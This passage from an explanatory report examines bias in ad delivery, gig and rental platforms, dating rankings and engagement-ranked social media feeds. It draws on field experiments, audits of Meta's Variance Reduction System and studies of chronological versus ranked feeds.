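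On Facebook the mix differed significantly, and qualifications could not justify the difference. The same method found no such skew on LinkedIn. This shows that the method doesn't always find skew, though it doesn't prove that LinkedIn's delivery is free of it.

The experiment rules out qualifications as the reason for the skew, but not differences in what people click on. If women click more often on ads for grocery delivery, a system that maximizes clicks will show them more of those ads. The platform's prediction is then correct, but a man who would have liked the Instacart job is less likely to hear of it because other men click on such ads less often. As Imana and colleagues point out, the law permits employers to prefer qualified candidates, but it is unsettled who is liable when an advertiser asks for clicks and the platform's method of getting them produces a discriminatory audience.

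An advertiser's choice between two reasonable objectives may be enough to change an ad's audience. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied Google search ads for a state government website that helps people start businesses. The agency's contractor had set up two campaigns that differed only in whether Google's software should maximize clicks on the ad or later clicks on useful links within the site. Over 31 weeks, men made up 55.0% of the audience for the ad-click campaign and 48.6% for the other, excluding people whose gender Google could not infer.

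Men were more likely to click on the first campaign's ad. In the second campaign, women were slightly more likely to use the site's resources. A system that optimises for clicks, because they are easier to obtain, could thus have favoured the group that used the service less. Corpus and Koenecke can't confirm that this caused the difference, because Google's auctions are closed to outsiders.

According to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, a 2024 study by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found that Meta steers ads for public colleges disproportionately to white users and ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users. This skew can do harm even if both groups see the same number of college ads, because the colleges differ in what they offer. Corpus and Koenecke describe the for-profit colleges in this research as "predatory".

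The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization, has sued Meta in Washington, D.C. Its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that the steering is unlawful racial discrimination. In July 2025 the court rejected Meta's request to dismiss the case (Equal Rights Center, 2025). That ruling lets the lawsuit go ahead but doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

### How Meta's Variance Reduction System works

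The most substantial response to skewed delivery so far is a system Meta built for housing ads under a legal settlement. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. The government objected to options that let advertisers target protected groups, a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and the software that chose who would see an ad.

The two sides settled at once, so no court tried the allegations. According to the Justice Department's summary, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed. It also stopped using the similar-users tool for housing ads and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. Meta (2023) announced the system in January 2023, after working with the government for more than a year.

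The VRS compares two numbers for each ad and each group. The eligible ratio is a baseline that describes the audience the advertiser chose:

eligible ratio = the group's impressions of all ads ÷ the eligible audience's impressions of all ads, over the past 30 days

The delivery ratio describes who saw this particular ad:

delivery ratio = this ad's impressions in the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

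The variance is half the total gap between them:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but the ad's delivery ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This means that a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. (Statisticians use "variance" for something else.)

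The baseline counts how many times ads are shown, so people who spend more time on Facebook carry more weight. If an advertiser selects 100 men and 100 women, and the women see 60% of all ads shown to these 200 people, the system will aim for 60% women.

Meta takes gender from users' profiles. It uses census data to estimate race from surnames and postcodes, and sorts people into Black, Hispanic, white and other. To protect privacy, it measures each ad's audience only in batches and adds random noise to the counts.

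Timmaraju and colleagues explain how Meta then corrects an imbalance. Whenever Meta could show someone a housing ad, one model determines whether to raise the ad's bid to improve gender balance, and another does the same for racial balance. Each model receives the direction of the ad's current imbalance, such as too few women, and a numerical summary of the user that leaves out gender and race. The models can therefore work only if Meta's other data about people, such as how they respond to ads, differs enough between the groups.

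If both models recommend raising the bid, the system multiplies it by a fixed amount before the auction. For example, an ad with a bid component of 0.20 and a quality score of 0.05 has a total of 0.25 and would lose to a rival with a total of 0.29. Multiplying the bid component by 1.3 raises the ad's total to 0.31, so it wins. Meta set the actual multiplier so that a housing ad would reach the top of the auction about 40% of the time. One version of the system lowers the bid unless both models recommend raising it.

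Meta tested that version for two weeks on its live service. The share of housing ads with a gender variance above 10% fell by 76%, and the share with a racial variance above 10% fell by 54%. When the system could only raise bids, the reductions were 54% for gender and 30% for race.

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within each limit. For ads with at least 1,000 impressions they are:

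| | Variance of 10% or less | Variance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 91.7% of ads | 84.5% of ads |
| Estimated race | 81.0% of ads | 61.0% of ads |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks whether Meta meets these requirements. Meta pays the firm, although the Justice Department had to approve the choice. Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies every four months. It runs no test ads, so it has little way to check whether the totals are right.

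### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues supplied that missing check in 2025. They ran each ad in two versions, one labelled as a housing ad, which turns on the VRS, and one without the label. Because real housing ads must carry the label, they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each version ran for a day with a budget of $20. The two versions went to separate but similar audiences so they would not bid against each other. Each of the six ads was tested three times for race and three times for gender, which made 36 pairs.

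Without the housing label, variance was above 10% in all 18 tests for race. With the label, it was below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance had less room to improve, because it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

These figures are partly circular. Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the audiences of the labelled ads, and those ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the test still shows that very different ads reached audiences with a similar racial mix once they had the label. The hair product ad, for example, had an audience that was 60–65% Black without the label and 43–44% Black with it.

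Alongside this improvement, the labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the advertiser paid 12% more per person reached. In four of the six tests with the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw the ad less than before. This is known as levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which rules meant to make automated decisions fairer leave some groups considerably worse off.

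Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets, but the system seems to do much less there. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10%. This suggests that Meta applies looser limits where no court requires strict ones. The test used one ad and three audiences and measured only race, so it can't show whether the VRS reduces the gender skew that earlier experiments found in job ads.

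The targets also leave gaps that a platform could exploit. Because they count impressions, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have a perfect score. They also give a small campaign the same weight as a huge one, because each ad counts equally. Meta may exempt 19% of ads from the 10% limit for race, and those could be the largest ads. In public data on 32,867 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions.

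Meta could therefore meet its target while leaving nearly four fifths of the ads people see uncorrected. There is no evidence that it does so, and the calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads. A simple remedy would be for the government to set separate targets for small and large campaigns.

### Splitting the budget between groups

According to Imana and colleagues, ads can be delivered fairly without this higher cost. They compared the VRS with a method that needs no bid multiplier. Instead of one $20 campaign, they ran four $5 campaigns aimed at white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, each group saw more of the ads than under the VRS, and each person cost less to reach.

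Most advertisers could not divide their budgets this way themselves, because they don't know the race of the people in their audience and can't target housing, job or credit ads by gender. Meta would have to do it for them, using the same estimates of race that the VRS already relies on.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences either. Corpus and Koenecke tested this approach on Google with the ads for the business website, which the targeting restrictions didn't cover. They split the money evenly between campaigns aimed at men and at women. In the campaign that maximized clicks, the men's share of the audience fell from 55.0% to 52.2%, and women still cost more to reach. In the other campaign, the men's share rose from 48.6% to 52.6%, replacing a slight skew towards women with a larger one towards men. To keep the audiences equal, an advertiser would have to keep adjusting the budgets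 as prices changed.

The split also raised the cost per thousand showings compared with the original campaigns. This is compatible with the Facebook result, which compared splitting with the VRS and not with an ordinary ad, so splitting a budget may still be the cheaper way to correct a skew.

Google can't infer everyone's gender, so campaigns aimed only at men or only at women miss unclassified users. Earlier research suggests these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, and a government agency has good reason to reach them. Corpus and Koenecke therefore also ran campaigns that combined one gender with the unclassified users. These cost less than the single-gender campaigns, but the men's share in the click campaign was 54.7%, and the difference from the original 55.0% could be due to chance.

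### Legal findings and the system's present status

Test ads have also led to official findings in Europe. The campaign group Global Witness placed job ads on Facebook in several countries and, with women's rights organizations, complained to equality bodies about who received them. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion about job ads in France. Indirect discrimination means that a rule or practice appears neutral but puts one sex at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

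Neither decision is legally binding. The two bodies can make findings and recommendations, but they can't fine Meta or order it to change its software. A complainant who wanted an enforceable order would have to go to court, where a judge could take the findings into account. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision.

The US settlement bound Meta for a limited time, with court oversight due to run until June 27, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, lists no extension. Unless a later order extended the oversight, both it and the outside review of Meta's results have ended.

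The VRS was apparently still running in mid-2026, when Corpus and Koenecke described it as the system that handles housing, job and credit ads on Meta's platforms. It is uncertain whether Meta has kept it at full strength since then. Researchers could find out by repeating the test with and without the housing label, at $20 an ad.

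## Field experiments and market data on bias among users

The audience for a test ad depends on the platform's guess about who will respond. On services for lodging, rides and odd jobs, users also choose whom to deal with, and some choose partly by race or sex. Software that ranks by predicted acceptance can learn this bias from past choices and make it worse. It can do so without data on race, because each person's history already includes the refusals and low ratings.

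Suppose two equally good cleaners, A and B, are listed on a hypothetical website. Because some customers are prejudiced, 10% of the people who see A's profile hire A, but only 9% of those who see B's hire B. The first place in the list gets 1,000 views a month and the second gets 400. If each cleaner had the first place half the time, A would get 70 jobs a month and B 63. If the site always puts the cleaner with the higher hiring rate first, A gets 100 and B gets 36. Prejudice alone would leave B with 10% fewer jobs than A, and the ranking widens the gap to 64%. B also collects fewer reviews, which may put off later customers, and the site has less data on how good B is.

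Researchers have measured parts of this loop, each on a different service. Field experiments measured the biased refusals, and company records from a home-repair platform show a link between lower ratings and lower pay. Researchers have mostly inferred that a lower rank leads to fewer jobs, and none of these studies followed the same people through the whole loop.

### Refused bookings and cancelled rides

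Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, tested how hosts on Airbnb, the short-term rental service, respond to guests' names. In July 2015 they set up twenty guest accounts without photos, identical except that ten had distinctively white names and ten distinctively African American names. They sent about 6,400 hosts in five US cities one message each, from an account chosen at random, asking about a weekend eight weeks away. Hosts said yes to about 50% of the guests with white names and 42% of the guests with African American names.

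The gap was about the same whether hosts shared the home with the guest or rented out the whole place, so worries about living with a stranger don't explain it well. It was much smaller, and possibly zero, among the 29% of hosts who had a recent review from a Black guest. This suggests that only some hosts discriminate, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the overall gap.

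If only some hosts discriminate, the software could respond to their refusals by lowering a Black guest's match score with those hosts alone and showing the guest more of the others. The guest would receive fewer refusals but also see fewer homes, and the hosts who discriminate would seldom have to refuse a Black guest. If the software instead lowered the guest's score with every host, some hosts' prejudice would reduce the guest's chances with all of them.

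Between 41% and 62% of the hosts who turned down or ignored a request failed to fill the dates, depending on how one counts hosts who took down their listing. At the median price of $163, less Airbnb's 3% fee, a refusal cost a host $64 to $98 on average. Airbnb also loses its fee when a home stays empty, so it has a commercial interest in hosts accepting these guests. The experiment can't fully separate race from class, because the names may suggest both. Most legal scholars at the time thought that US discrimination law did not apply to many of Airbnb's smaller hosts.

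Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on ride services in *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*. Passengers took nearly 1,000 rides on set routes in Boston, choosing at random between accounts with African American-sounding and white-sounding names. Uber drivers saw the name only after accepting a ride, and were twice as likely to then cancel if the name sounded African American. Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting, and it had no effect on cancellations. They may still have discriminated, because a driver could avoid a passenger by not accepting the ride.

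The extra cancellations did not measurably lengthen waits for an Uber, presumably because another driver was usually close by. By contrast, Black taxi riders had both more cancellations and longer waits in a study by Brown listed in *No matter what the name, we're all the same?* But even a cancellation that doesn't delay the rider stays in the company's records. DiDi's dispatch formula uses the predicted chance that a driver will cancel. A system of that kind could learn to give lower scores to passengers whose rides drivers often cancel, or to the neighbourhoods where those passengers live. Ge and colleagues did not test whether Uber's system did so.

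### Airbnb's later measurements

The Airbnb experiment is now more than eleven years old, and the company has since changed when hosts see a guest's photo. It also publishes its own figures for the United States. Its "booking success rate" is the share of reservations that go through after a guest clicks "Reserve". For 2021, Airbnb took a random sample of 750,000 requests and judged each guest's race from their first name and photo, as Fortune (2022) reported. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares the results with those for 2023:

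| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Success rate, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Black guests' failure rate ÷ white guests' failure rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

Airbnb emphasizes that the gap nearly halved. Failed bookings became rarer for everyone, but the last row, calculated from the same figures, shows that a Black guest's booking was still 37% more likely to fail than a white guest's, compared with 46% two years earlier.

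These gaps are not comparable with the 8 points in the experiment, where each host had to answer a stranger without reviews. Airbnb's rate includes Instant Book reservations, which hosts don't have to approve, so the gap is probably wider among the requests that hosts decide on. Airbnb attributes the improvement partly to making Instant Book available to more guests and to reminding hosts more prominently about pending requests, but it's impossible to tell from the totals how much each change helped.

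The measure also leaves out people who gave up before clicking "Reserve" and homes that guests never saw. If a platform showed guests only the hosts who were likely to accept them, its success rate would rise without any host becoming less prejudiced. Airbnb does not describe doing this, but the measure could not detect it.

Among Airbnb's data, the figures on reviews come closest to showing the loop. The company found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and that guests with reviews were more likely to get a booking. A study by Cui and colleagues found that a review on a guest's page can reduce discrimination. Refusals probably contribute to the shortage of reviews, since a guest who can't stay anywhere can't be reviewed, but this is an inference. Black guests might also have fewer reviews because they joined later or travel less. Airbnb now makes it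 easier for the booking guest's travel companions to receive reviews too.

Complaints about individual hosts continue. *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, July 2026) reported that a Georgia woman was suing Airbnb and a property owner, alleging discrimination because she is Black.

### Ratings and search position

On sites where customers pick from a list of workers, ratings can affect both whom customers see first and whom they hire. Hannák, Wagner and colleagues studied this in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), using data from TaskRabbit, where people hire help for household jobs, and Fiverr, which sells online work such as logo design. In late 2015 they collected the profiles of all 3,707 TaskRabbit workers and a sample of 9,788 from Fiverr. Paid helpers judged each worker's race and gender from the profile photo. The researchers compared workers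 who had similar experience and activity on the site.

Black workers had lower ratings on both TaskRabbit and Fiverr. The difference on TaskRabbit was tiny, with an average score of 0.97 out of 1 compared with 0.98 for white workers. White women on TaskRabbit received 10% fewer reviews than comparable white men, and Black men on Fiverr received about 32% fewer. Fiverr's workers never meet their customers, so they can hide their race by leaving out a photo, but workers without a photo had fewer reviews and lower ratings.

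In TaskRabbit's search results, white men held position 6.5 out of 15 on average and Black men 7.4, according to Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers*. The other results don't fit well with ratings as the cause of this gap. Black and Asian women ranked above white women, and the disadvantaged groups differed from city to city. Fiverr's search results showed no such pattern, despite its larger differences in reviews. TaskRabbit said that reviews affected its ranking but carried relatively little weight, and Fiverr disputed the study, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA: Study finds racial & gender discrimination on gig economy websites*.

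Hannák and colleagues could not see how well anyone did the work, so they can't prove that prejudice caused the lower ratings. They also had no data on hiring. Earlier research found that people mostly clicked on the first few search results, so the researchers infer that workers who rank lower get fewer jobs.

Platforms can also give less work to people with low ratings or close their accounts, as *Resilience through resistance* explains. It reports that 19% of taxi drivers and 15% of delivery workers on such platforms have had an account deactivated, though not necessarily because of ratings. Customer bias also occurs outside these platforms. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes evidence that customers of a US restaurant chain may discriminate against workers by race and gender.

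### Replacing stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down

The best evidence on what biased ratings cost comes from a home-repair platform that changed its rating scale. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles published their study of the platform in *Nature* in 2025. Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that they used the company's records of 100,759 completed jobs and 69,971 customer ratings from the United States and Canada. The researchers keep the company's name confidential.

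Under the old five-star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. White workers got top marks in 86.9% of their ratings and non-white workers in 83.4%, according to Rotman School of Management's *When star ratings turn sour*. Yet non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

A difference of 0.07 stars could matter this much because the platform used workers' average ratings to place them in pay brackets, which set their share of the revenue from later jobs. In a hypothetical example, a worker with an average of at least 4.75 keeps $100 from a $200 job, and a worker below 4.75 keeps $91. A worker rated 4.72 would then earn 9% less than one rated 4.79 for doing the same repair equally well.

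The platform then replaced the stars, without announcing the change, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down showing whether the customer would use the worker again. Afterwards both groups received the top rating about 95% of the time, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy. Among workers who joined after the switch, there was no racial gap in earnings for the same job.

Customers and workers could not prepare for the change because they did not know about it in advance, so the new scale is a likely cause of the improvement. But the company did not assign the scales at random, and the earnings result compares new workers with people who had worked under the old system. Something else may have changed at the same time.

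Fewer rating options could help partly because they leave no room for a small markdown. A customer with a slight bias can give four stars instead of five and still think of it as praise. But about 85% of customers on the platform gave five stars, so a four pulled a worker's average down. With only two options, the same customer would have to rate good work as bad to mark the worker down, and few people with a mild bias would do that.

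The two-point scale may also change what customers think about. When asked "How good was it?", they may consider how much they liked the worker, whereas when asked "Was it good?", they may focus on the repair. The researchers tested this in online experiments, described in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale reduced this effect.

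In another version, participants kept all five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Those with stronger biases rated non-white workers more favourably than similarly biased people who weren't given this instruction. Participants given the instruction could still have taken off one star, so the lack of room for a markdown can't be the whole explanation. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, DeCelles calls this the study's most interesting discovery. The finding also means a platform might get some of the benefit by rewording its question. The researchers warn that people in online experiments may guess the study's purpose and hide their views.

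One objection is that a thumbs-up can't distinguish an excellent plumber from an adequate one. The researchers reply that star ratings barely did either, since most customers gave five stars. They add that a platform could ask several yes-or-no questions about different parts of the job. Their data covered only men, so they can't say whether women would benefit equally.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do not always prevent racial gaps. TaskRabbit used them in 2015, when Hannák and colleagues found slightly lower scores for Black workers. It also gave an "Elite" label to busy workers with at least 98% positive reviews, a cutoff that matched the white average and was just above the Black average. Any rating scale can produce unequal results if a platform attaches a large reward to a tiny difference in ratings. The home-repair company could probably have narrowed its pay gap even with stars,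 by making pay rise gradually with ratings instead of in steps.

### Whose preferences a dating service amplifies

A repair platform can ask customers to judge the repair and ignore who did it, but a dating service can't ask its users to ignore the person, because that is what they are choosing. The law bars many landlords from refusing a tenant because of race, but it lets people choose a partner for any reason.

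The service still decides whose profiles users see. CoupLink, the Japanese dating service, scores a pair by multiplying four probabilities, and the invented values used earlier gave a score of 1.8%. Suppose men like women from one ethnic group 24% of the time instead of 30%, all else being equal. Pairs with these women then score 1.44%. If each man's list has ten places and enough women score 1.8% to fill it, this difference of one fifth in men's likes keeps women from the group off the list entirely. The software then collects no new likes for them that might correct its estimate.

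This is an inference from the formula, not a finding about CoupLink. CoupLink's models make a separate prediction for each pair, so a man who has often liked women from the group might still see them. But a new user has no history, so the software has to guess from what similar people liked. A man with no racial preference could get a list based on other men's preferences and have no way of telling.

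People who oppose intervention appeal to autonomy. Choosing whom to date is about as personal as a decision can be, and nobody has a right to be desired. An operator that reorders profiles to improve its users' tastes is manipulating them, even if the cause is good. It would also have to record or guess everyone's ethnicity. The people it wanted to help might receive more rejections, or hostile messages, from users who did not want to see them. And some minority users look for a partner who shares their language or religion, which need not involve contempt for anyone else.

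These are good reasons to respect the choices a user has made, but they don't justify filling one user's list according to the choices of others. The operator has already intervened by choosing a ranking objective, and a list that hides a group also limits the autonomy of users who would have liked to meet members of that group. If people's tastes depend partly on whom they meet, the ranking may strengthen the preferences it is meant only to predict. How much tastes depend on whom people meet is an empirical question, and the case for intervening should not rest on this effect alone.

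A limited intervention can address much of both arguments. The service could keep learning from each user's own likes but stop using ethnic patterns in other people's likes to predict what that user wants. It could also reserve a few places in the list of suggested profiles for those that have rarely been shown. Users could still pass over anyone. Removing an ethnicity filter from the search page would not have the same effect, because the match score could still reflect those ethnic patterns. Guaranteeing each group a share of places in the list would go further, but the autonomy argument against it is stronger.

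The autonomy argument is much weaker for hosts and drivers, since they sell a service to the public. Hosts who share their home have some claim to choose who sleeps there, but the gap in the Airbnb experiment was just as large when guests would have had the place to themselves.

A dating service could measure how far its ranking overstates users' preferences by showing a random sample of users some profiles that the ranking had left out. It would then compare how often they liked these profiles with how often they liked the usual ones. It should also count replies and reports of abuse, because users who receive likes may still be ignored or insulted.

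## Experiments and surveys on ranking by engagement

Researchers have compared what social media rankings select with what they leave out. They collect the posts that a platform's software chose for a person, add posts chosen another way, and ask the person about both. The added posts usually come from a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts the person follows, newest first.

A feed ranked by engagement may not show people more of what they say they want, because they may also react to posts they aren't glad to see. The economic models of impulsive and considered choice give reasons to think this happens, but they don't measure how large the gap between engagement and stated preferences is on a real platform.

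### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed for 806 US users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. The participant then rated all of these tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order.

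For each tweet, participants said which emotions its author expressed and which emotions the tweet made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether its author was hostile to the other political side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it on Twitter.

The table shows the main differences, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

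| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

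Twitter's ranking clearly favoured angry tweets. The last two rows show whether participants, who had chosen which accounts to follow, also preferred the tweets it selected. They wanted its political selections less than the tweets they would have seen in date order, so the ranking of political tweets can't be defended as giving people what they like. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the engagement feed, so the audit doesn't show that people dislike engagement ranking as a whole.

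The engagement feed raises overall satisfaction very little, even though Twitter's own experiments found that it makes people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues had also expected the feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility and more happiness than the engagement feed. However, most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may prefer a calmer feed partly because it agrees with them.

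In a small change to the ranking, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility. The resulting feed had much less hostility and no extra tilt towards the reader's own side. The choice of tweets was limited, because half of the twenty came from the engagement feed, which may have included few courteous tweets from political opponents.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. People also often follow accounts that the ranking once showed them, so the chronological feed reflects some of the ranking's influence and isn't a neutral baseline. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi also found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional content than a chronological feed. Among tweets from accounts that far-left participants followed, it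 amplified those from far-left accounts by about 22%.

### Replies to posts that people disagree with

One explanation for the mismatch is that the system misinterprets arguments. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X in autumn 2024. They correlated each person's values, such as caring or tradition, with the values that a language model detected in posts. The correlation runs from −1 (opposite priorities) to 1 (identical priorities).

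The values expressed in posts from accounts that people followed correlated moderately with their own (0.30). But the values that made X more likely to promote a post from those accounts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to had almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to object. In the formula that X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, so arguing with a post could easily bring a user more posts of the same kind to argue with.

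Epstein and colleagues did not test this loop directly. Their data on participants' own behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions were replies.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Milli and colleagues asked about single tweets read in one sitting. To learn how months of ranking affect people, researchers have to change the feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did this on Facebook and Instagram in a joint project with Meta, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of consenting US users had chronological feeds while the others kept Meta's ranked feeds.

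People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both services, but *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut the share of uncivil content by almost half, which fits the Twitter audit. But it also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, since switching to date order removes any benefits of the ranking as well as its harms.

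Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how far apart people's political opinions were, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics. Turnout did not change measurably either. One related experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, and another cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on political attitudes.

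These results are good evidence that a few months of chronological order won't make Americans less polarized, but weaker evidence that ranking never affected anyone's views. Participants' friends still used ranked feeds and chose what to share from them. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may also learn to write more of them, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment that changes the feeds of a small share of users can't measure that effect.

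Meta also changed the ranked feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% while the changes may have been in force.

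The emergency measures could account for a good part of the ranked feed's advantage. In the original experiment, the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, or about 59 items for every 100. If the measures had lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78 items, still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. This probably overcorrects, because the drop began nearly six weeks into the experiment. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently.

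Michael Wagner, the professor appointed to observe the collaboration with Meta, said that the company had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, but he called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. In summer 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand.

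Among that quarter, people who switched to the ranked feed used X more than those who stayed with date order. Their political views also moved to the right. About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to date order had no significant effect on any of these views.

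The accounts people followed may explain the difference. X's ranking promoted posts by political activists and cut the share of posts from news organizations from 27% to 11%. New users of the ranked feed began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. People who leave the ranked feed still follow the accounts it led them to, so they continue to see many of the same posts. Most participants in the Meta study had probably used ranked feeds for years, which could be why removing the ranking changed so little.

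Another possible explanation is that the chronological group had deliberately rejected X's default, and people who do that may respond differently to a new feed. Gauthier and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The rightward shift is also specific to X in 2023. It seems to have come from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views barely moved.

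As in the Meta study, neither switch affected people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other party. Neither switch changed their life satisfaction either, so the ranked feed increased use of X without detectably improving or harming well-being. Life satisfaction is a blunt measure, however. If a feed saved or wasted a few minutes of someone's day, the effect would be lost among everything else that happened to them in seven weeks.

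### Paying to leave alone and paying for everyone to leave

Economists often measure the value of a free service by asking how much money people would need to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this measure is misleading for social media, because someone who gives up a popular app alone is cut off from friends who still use it. The large sums people ask for to give up social media may reflect how much they would mind being left out.

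Their experiment involved more than 1,000 US college students and the apps TikTok and Instagram. It was incentivized, meaning that students' answers could affect what they actually received. A brief on the 2023 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* gives the amounts:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users would need to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave | $28 | $10 |
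| Share of active users who are worse off because the app exists | 64% | 48% |

The first two rows are consistent because they compare the app with different things. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to users and they would pay $28 for everyone to leave, then being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$28 to them. They would need to be paid $59 to leave while everyone else stays, so being the only one without it is worth −$87. Both are worse for users than a world without TikTok, but the standard measure records the $59 difference between them as a benefit.

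In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. The trap also explains why almost every user in the sample would pay for access under present conditions, as Brookings (2026) reports. Measuring only whether people join and stay would not reveal the trap.

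College students may feel more pressure to be on these apps than older people do. People also leave large platforms despite such pressure. According to *How Have Social Media Experiences Changed from March-September 2023*, the number of US adults using X fell by 14% in six months. A trap of this kind puts whoever leaves first at a disadvantage, but it doesn't stop everyone from leaving.

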